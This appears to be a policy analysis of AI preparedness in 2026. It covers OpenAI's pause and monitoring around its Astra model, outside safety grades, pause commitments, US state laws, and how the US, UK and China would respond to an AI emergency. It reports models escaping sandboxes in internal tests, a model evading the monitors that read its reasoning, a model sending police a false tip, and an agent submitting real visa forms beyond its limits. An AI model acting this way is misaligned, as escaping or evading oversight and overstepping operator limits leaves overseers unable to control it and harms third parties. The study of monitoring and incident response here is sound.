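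On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to stop the work.

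OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

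Outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported the Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had never done this. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results are good evidence that OpenAI measured the danger correctly, but they don't show whether it contained the danger.

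### What OpenAI had ready

OpenAI had prepared well for some parts of this episode and badly for others.

| | Before the July incident | Added or strengthened by the release of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding | Written thresholds, an advisory group and a rule for Critical models | A plan to revise the framework |
| Protection against misuse by customers | Trained refusals, automatic filters and later checks for abuse | Refusal of 91.5% of test attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
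| Monitoring of training and tests | Focused on the largest training runs | All reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Containment | Sandboxes that models escaped | Stronger isolation from the internet and from other internal systems |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | Monitoring of coding agents | Behaviour tests that a model must pass first, then a period of restricted use |

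The written rules helped because OpenAI had defined Critical ability in advance, so its staff did not have to invent a definition while a commercially valuable model was awaiting release. They could also build on the customer safeguards from their work on High models. OpenAI says those safeguards would have prevented the July incident, but they were designed for customer use, and the models escaped during internal tests.

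OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm, so it cannot easily defend the lack of monitoring by calling the danger unforeseeable. In April 2025 it warned in its framework that models able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could compromise its ability to control every other risk. By December it was planning for models with High hacking ability. It still did not extend an existing safeguard to the tests where the harm was likely to begin.

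The cost-loss rule supports the same conclusion. Suppose a round of tests uses $500,000 of computing power, so monitoring adds $100,000. If an escape would cost $20 million and monitoring would prevent half of that loss, monitoring is worth paying for when the chance of an escape exceeds 1%. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident that placed tempting targets around the assigned task. Without its customer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not have the 56% figure in June, but it could have run a similar test.

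The better controls took a great deal of engineering and delayed important research. They also may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. In September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its behaviour tests does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

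OpenAI was least prepared for the Critical level. In 2025 it had not yet specified the safeguards that a Critical model would need, and it expected to update its framework before it had such a model. It was still planning the update on 18 August 2026. Its rule was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. From 7 August OpenAI halted some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It confirmed Astra's Critical rating on the day it declared the safeguards sufficient.

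A strict reader could say that all development should have stopped on 7 August, while OpenAI could reply that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. The framework allows either reading because it leaves the decision to OpenAI's overall judgment of the evidence. An if-then commitment is much weaker when the company that made it also decides whether the condition has been met.

Outsiders could not be sure who was doing this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

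By November OpenAI had tightened its controls again. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the 18th, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to release. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A fast stop matters most when it is automatic. If people have to decide and first take up to an hour to raise and check the alarm, as the August targets allowed, being able to stop the output within 35 seconds makes little difference.

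### Weaker promises to pause

If a company reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready, it can keep an if-then commitment only by waiting. In its 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

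The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered this a broken commitment, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth much. These critics have a point, since competition was already obvious in the industry in 2023 and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. But Anthropic may also be right that keeping the promise could increase the danger to the public, if a pause would only hand the lead to a more reckless company.

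Anthropic kept a conditional commitment to delay a model that could automate its AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It made further commitments for cases where it is confident that other developers are meeting similar standards. The change was meant to deal with competition, but it has revived the argument about when AI capabilities will arrive, because Anthropic now has to forecast its rivals' progress to know whether it must wait.

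OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since 2025. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards in secret, but two companies could still both end up with weak safeguards if each stays only slightly safer than a reckless third.

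In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. It argued that a pause would need agreement among several well-funded companies and rules on when it would begin and end, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. Both positions are sensible, but they also give each company a reason not to stop first.

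Yet both companies slowed down that year. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behaviour. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

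*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors will always punish caution. The delay also shows that a company can pause without having promised to. But if Anthropic had made a promise, outsiders would have known in advance what would trigger the pause and what the company had to achieve before resuming.

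### Limits based on measured ability

A shared limit might help if competition makes it hard for one company to wait. Anthropic said in October that policies on dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research, and it plans to publish a proposal by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the November delay, called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He would also bar companies from training or releasing models that reach certain thresholds unless safety improves to match. He still opposes a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

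On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the companies would revise the limits over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

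To calculate perplexity, take the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, each word or part of a word) that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to calculate and gives companies a single number to compare, provided they all use the same text and divide it up in the same way.

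Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that the limit would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which could make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text. This objection is strong because a model could become far more dangerous while staying within the limit.

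Unlike a perplexity limit, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes the danger itself, but it is harder to check. OpenAI needed several weeks of tests and expert judgment to decide whether a model had reached it. A shared limit could use perplexity as an easily measured early alarm and direct tests of dangerous abilities for the final decision, though the alarm would have to be set low enough to allow for gains from reinforcement learning.

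Measuring the speed of progress instead of its level raises the same difficulties. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a year at double the rate is equivalent to using 81 times as much, or two normal years' growth. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress was close to that threshold but very uncertain, and METR may have used a different baseline from Anthropic's. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

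## How outsiders grade AI companies' preparedness

People outside an AI company can grade its preparations, but they usually lack an auditor's access to its staff and records. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes such grades twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It hopes that making safety practices easy to compare will put reputational pressure on companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and France's Mistral.

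### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine completed. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
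| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety tests, privacy, past incidents, military work |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, positions on AI laws |

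Seven outside experts on AI and its governance graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer could base a grade mostly on one indicator and nearly ignore another. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A counts as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, a D as 1 and an F as 0, and a plus or minus changes a grade by about 0.3.

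| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. The scorecard appears to round down, so OpenAI gets a C even though its score is only 0.02 below a C+. The text of the same report lists its grade as a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise Anthropic to a B- and leave Mistral as the only company with an F.

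Averaging also hides weak domains, as it did in the health indices. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ in existential safety. If the worst domain set the overall grade, as the worst area does for most American military units, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

The overall grade also combines readiness for future dangers with present conduct. For example, reviewers criticised Anthropic for some of its military work. That is a serious matter, but a regulator can learn little from it about whether Anthropic could contain an escaped model.

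### What the existential safety grades measure

In this domain, the institute grades how prepared companies are for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators are the company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy". They did better than the rest only because they had done more safety research and given outside researchers more support.

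A D+ is not an estimate of the chance that a company will cause a catastrophe. A company could raise its grade by publishing more research without getting better at stopping a dangerous model. One reviewer made a similar complaint, that "detection is not prevention", about relying on methods that inspect a model's inner workings.

The reviewers did notice one weakness shortly before it mattered. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal use before that use began. In July, OpenAI's models escaped during internal tests that nobody was monitoring. The reviewers did not predict the escape, and earlier outside testing might not have prevented it, but they were right to worry about what happens inside a company before it releases a model.

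### SaferAI's ratings of written promises

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only a company's safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fixed the weights in advance, and gave a firm promise more credit than a phrase such as "we may consider". They published a quotation and their reasons for every score.

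This makes SaferAI's ratings easier to check than the index. A reader who disagrees with a score can look up the passage and the reasoning behind it. The institute publishes its evidence and some of its reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential. If three reviewers give a company a B in one domain and a fourth gives it an F, the average is 2.25, a C, and outsiders can't tell this panel from one whose members all gave the company grades close to a C.

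The two sets of ratings agree fairly well on the five companies that have published frameworks and appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI's score | Index grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for this domain. The absolute levels also mean little, since a B- sounds respectable and 34% sounds like a failure. The scores may differ partly because SaferAI rated an Anthropic policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI also compares AI companies with industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

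A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting promises that a rival has already shown to be practical. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of danger it had not already listed. Britain's pandemic planners had the same weakness when they prepared for influenza and little else.

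A framework can score well and still be inadequate. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could define a threshold clearly but set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company may also ignore its own policy. xAI promised to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. SaferAI disclosed a possible conflict of interest of its own, because it had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

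### Do better grades mean better preparation?

Both graders depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful, and it cannot grade spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely disclose it. A company will therefore score too low if it has strong safeguards but publishes little about them, or too high if it behaves worse than its documents suggest.

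The index also rewards disclosure directly. In the information sharing domain, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Neither shows that a company could handle an emergency. All three leaders earned their best grade in this domain, and judging by the letter grades, leaving it out would lower their averages without changing their order.

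Graders still have good reason to reward some kinds of disclosure, because outsiders cannot check a safeguard they have never heard of. But a grader could report openness separately from readiness, so that a company could not make up for a weak safeguard by describing it candidly.

The choice of reviewers matters too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to some comparisons, but it does not excuse Mistral's lack of a published safety framework. Controls added by customers would not stop a criminal who downloaded the model.

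Nobody has yet shown that companies with better grades cause less harm, and nine companies are too few to settle the question by comparing grades with incidents. The reviewers also found gaps in the companies' direct tests of danger. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model increased people's ability to cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

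Even at a highly graded company, readiness on paper can differ from readiness when tested. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026 and found gaps.

### Holding a company to its own forecast

Graders can avoid part of the dispute over timelines by checking whether a company's preparations are consistent with its own predictions. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* contrasted companies' weak safety measures with their stated goal of matching or exceeding human abilities within the decade. That December, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told *Fortune* that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

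Suppose a company tells investors in December 2026 that there is a 50% chance its models will be able to replace its research staff by the end of 2028. Its engineers say a system to contain such models would take two years to build, and the company has not started building one. An outsider can criticise the company without deciding whether 50% is right. If the company replies that the true chance is only 2%, it admits that it gave investors a bad forecast.

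This test combines the two standards. The company's forecast determines how prepared it should be, and its preparation is some evidence of whether it believes the forecast. The test also discourages exaggeration, since a company that promises investors extraordinary models by 2028 must have safeguards to match by then.

The test is flawed because it rewards companies for giving low probabilities. Suppose a rival builds equally powerful models but puts the chance of their arrival at 2%. The table applies the cost-loss rule to three safeguards against the harm such models could do, assuming for simplicity that their arrival would make the harm certain. It also shows the result if the judge decides that no careful forecaster could have gone below 10% and holds the rival to that minimum.

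| Cost-loss ratio of the safeguard | Company that forecasts 50% | Rival that forecasts 2% | Rival held to a minimum of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Required | Required | Required |
| 5% | Required | Not required | Required |
| 30% | Required | Not required | Not required |

The minimum requires the rival to adopt the second safeguard, but only the more candid company has to adopt the third. A judge could reduce the rival's advantage by applying the same independent estimate to both companies whenever the evidence supports one. Regulators can also require forecasts, as the EU's code does, and score those that resolve soon, which would show whether a company kept guessing low.

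Consistency between a company's predictions and its preparations cannot be the only test. According to the institute, for example, Mistral's leaders regularly downplay the risks from frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. A company that expects no danger is consistent when it prepares for none, but the index's reviewers still gave Mistral an F for existential safety because they applied the same standards to every company.

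### What the laws require

Governments have begun to turn the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that three US state laws and the EU's code share four requirements. Developers must write a safety framework, assess their models' risks, take measures to reduce them, and disclose the framework, often with sensitive parts removed. The laws and the code differ more in how outsiders check the results.

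| Rules | What companies must provide | Independent check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, risk reports on models and reports of serious incidents | Optional, but a company must disclose whether it used one | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Optional, with the same duty to disclose | Signed in December 2025 and since amended |
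| Illinois's SB 315 | A public safety framework, a report before releasing a new model, and incident reports | A yearly audit of the company's compliance | Signed on 6 July 2026; most duties begin on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit rules in a separate wave |
| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework for the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act |

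None of them requires a company to prove in a drill or a surprise test that its staff could detect and stop a dangerous model. Illinois comes closest among the states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's audit as a move beyond relying only on documents that developers write themselves. But confirming that a company followed its plan does not show that the plan works. An outside evaluation under the EU code may show how dangerous a model is without showing that the company could contain it.

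Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises encourages them to promise vaguely, as the consistency test does. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company can hardly break a promise to "consider" monitoring its internal tests, so that promise is safer to make than one to monitor every test. The fine is also small. A company that saved $5 million by skipping a promised safeguard would still be at least $4 million ahead after a single fine.

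There is still a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure suits a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence that later rules will need. Companies know their models best, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and gives the government ways to check what they say. Singer and colleagues add that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

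The July escape exposed a gap in that information. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident. The law was meant to produce evidence about AI risk, but it missed one of the most informative events of its first year.

California may soon require much more. It recently passed laws creating a system of independent organisations that can verify AI safety and a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further recommendations, which are not yet law. Under these, the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and release. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown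 in an emergency. CSIS, whose analysis ran to June, had found little support for compulsory shutdown powers.

The value of the shutdown rule would depend on how the state verifies the procedures. An inspector who just read them would learn only that a company has a plan. If she ordered an unannounced shutdown of a replica of the real system, she could time the staff and check whether any copy of the model was still running.

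## How ready governments are for an AI emergency

In an AI emergency, a government must detect the incident, decide who is in charge, act with legal authority, and recover afterwards. California's proposed power to order an immediate shutdown would be of little use if the state learned of an emergency too late, or if nobody knew which official could give the order.

Suppose a model copies itself from an AI company's computers onto a cloud provider's machines at midnight on a Friday. An engineer sees the alert at 2 a.m. and needs to know whom to call in government. The duty officer who answers needs to know which official can decide what to do, and that official needs legal authority to order the provider to switch the machines off. Before the company runs the model again, investigators must find out how it escaped and whether any copies remain.

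The response fails if any of these four steps fails. If a government completes each step 80% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole response succeeds 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

### What would count as ready

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues described a scenario in which employees at a leading company fear that a new model will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control but don't know whom to tell. Their paper proposes several ways for the government to learn of such a danger. Officials would interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month, and staff a hotline with people who can recognise an AI emergency. They would also test models and monitor the online forums where people discuss breakthroughs.

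Within 48 hours of a warning like this one, the government would halt work on the model, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and someone who steals them may be able to run the model. A government can do little once a foreign state has the weights, so Wasil and colleagues want governments to prepare for theft mainly by preventing it. By that standard, a country that guards its models poorly isn't ready, even if it has an excellent response team.

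In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Without a threshold, the duty officer in the example could spend hours debating whether copies on a few rented machines amount to an emergency. Somani and colleagues also warn that firewalls and other ordinary defences may not be enough, especially if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

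CNAS would look at whether a government knows what the latest AI can do, can change policy quickly, and can contain the damage from an incident. It recommends contingency plans for particular scenarios, regular exercises with companies and non-profits, and a process for reviewing each incident. It also recommends that officials plan how to make testing and information sharing compulsory, in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

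In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) focus more on prevention. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and want regulators to make developers adopt safety frameworks.

| Scheme | What a ready government would have | Where it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Sources inside companies, an emergency unit, plans with triggers, regular drills | Several agencies may act on the same warning unless one is clearly in charge |
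| Somani and colleagues | A shared definition of lost control, agreed warning signs, fast containment | People may misuse a model that is still under its operator's control |
| CNAS | Technical staff, adaptable policies, practised links between agencies and companies | Companies may stop sharing information voluntarily |
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies that test for dangerous abilities and commit to safeguards in advance | An unexpected danger may get past the safeguards |

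These schemes mostly list things to set up, so a government could adopt nearly all of one and still take a day to find the right official. Mengesha and colleagues' scenario method exposes such gaps better, but it doesn't show how long each step would take in practice.

### The United States

The US government has shown that it can act forcefully against an AI company, but has done less to prepare for an emergency that requires a response from many agencies. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary system for testing new models. The order directs national security officials to build a classified test of hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a participating developer's model exceeds a secret threshold, officials may then ask for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to selected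 "trusted partners".

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

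The Commerce Department's action is good evidence that the government can find a legal power and use it. It is much weaker evidence that the government could handle the Friday-night emergency, because Anthropic is an American company that could withdraw its own models when told to. An order to a developer can't recall copies that have already escaped or that criminals have downloaded.

Outsiders also have little basis for judging whether the government uses its powers proportionately. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish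 who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal.

A second round of action followed in the autumn. Defense One's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported the new order and accord on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. Days later, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It soon told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

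The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system for companies to warn the government of incidents. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Trump has called the accord with AI leaders "morally binding", which leaves open what happens if a company ignores it.

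On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) divides them into five stages:

| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Install technical controls and get its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors themselves |
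| Respond | Preserve and analyse evidence, and shut the activity down |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly |

This is sensible advice, and the recovery step addresses the temptation to restart a valuable model before anyone understands what went wrong. But the advice is for companies, and the government's own preparations are less advanced. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the country's existing incident response plans. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a federal workshop with more than 400 participants, was still "sketching the problem space". NIST's November bulletin about the workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists as future work updating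 the federal guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's main strength is technical knowledge. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister said that the country's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026). Narayan compared Britain's position with the early factory laws, which achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Unlike the factory inspectors, who had laws to enforce, the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and the Commons committee found that the government cannot halt a model's deployment.

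In October, British officials were still working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Britain therefore can't assume that its plans for floods or ordinary cyberattacks will be fast enough.

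On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee makes it clearer who is in charge of policy, but a group of ministers is poorly suited to making urgent decisions overnight unless it has already delegated the power to somebody on duty. In December the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) discussed what the government could still do to manage the risks.

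Burnham spoke soon after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigators had not finished their work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he ordered an investigation, a review of lessons for the rest of government, and a review of every department's cyber defences. He also promised to pass a bill requiring essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But the government has committed only to review whether the bill should cover its own services, so the bill could pass without protecting departments such as Work and Pensions.

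### China

China has a more established system for all kinds of emergencies. Its emergency response law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Since the early 2000s, a national framework has set out who is responsible for each part. Zhang and colleagues report that the national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

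Official guidance from September 2025 applies the same four phases to companies that offer generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Companies must also register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before release.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider China's preparation for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped. Most current rules concern harmful content and ordinary security problems, so a company could pass its assessment without showing that it can contain a model that is copying itself. Listing AI beside earthquakes shows that officials take the danger seriously. But China can respond to earthquakes because it has trained rescue teams and long practice, and listing AI doesn't create an equivalent for it.

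| Task | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Voluntary testing; a reporting system in development | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | Compulsory assessments before release; guidance on monitoring |
| Decide who is in charge | A task force with 120 days to settle the government's approach | A cabinet committee; plans for AI agents in development | A national framework for all emergencies |
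| Act legally | Export controls, used in June 2026 | No power to halt a model's deployment | Power to require an assessment before release |
| Recover | Voluntary practices for companies | Reviews after the attack on the benefits department | Guidance that companies assess their own response |

Most of these entries are evidence of readiness on paper. The June withdrawal tested one American power in a real case, but only against a company that was able to comply.

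### Why a report is not a response

Governments have moved faster on incident reporting than on most other preparations. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are useful, but they do little good if a company takes months to notice the incident.

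Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Even if Anthropic had told the police as soon as it found out, they would still have had the false tip for about two months. A regulator that published only the time between detection and report would make Anthropic look much quicker than it was.

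In another case, a model was supposed to practise filling in a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the live site. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

Under the federal practices, this kind of event is a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and breaches limits set by its operator. The event doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into it. An emergency team must stop the model in a control incident, but look for the attacker if there is one. It may be hard to tell which is happening in the first hour, so the team should prepare to do both until it knows.

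The agencies also ask for reports of near misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. Hoefer argues that near misses show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, while an accident shows only what failed once. Suppose a company reports 40 near misses in a year, and in 30 of them the same filter stopped the agent at the last moment. The company has learned, without an accident, that it depends heavily on that filter.

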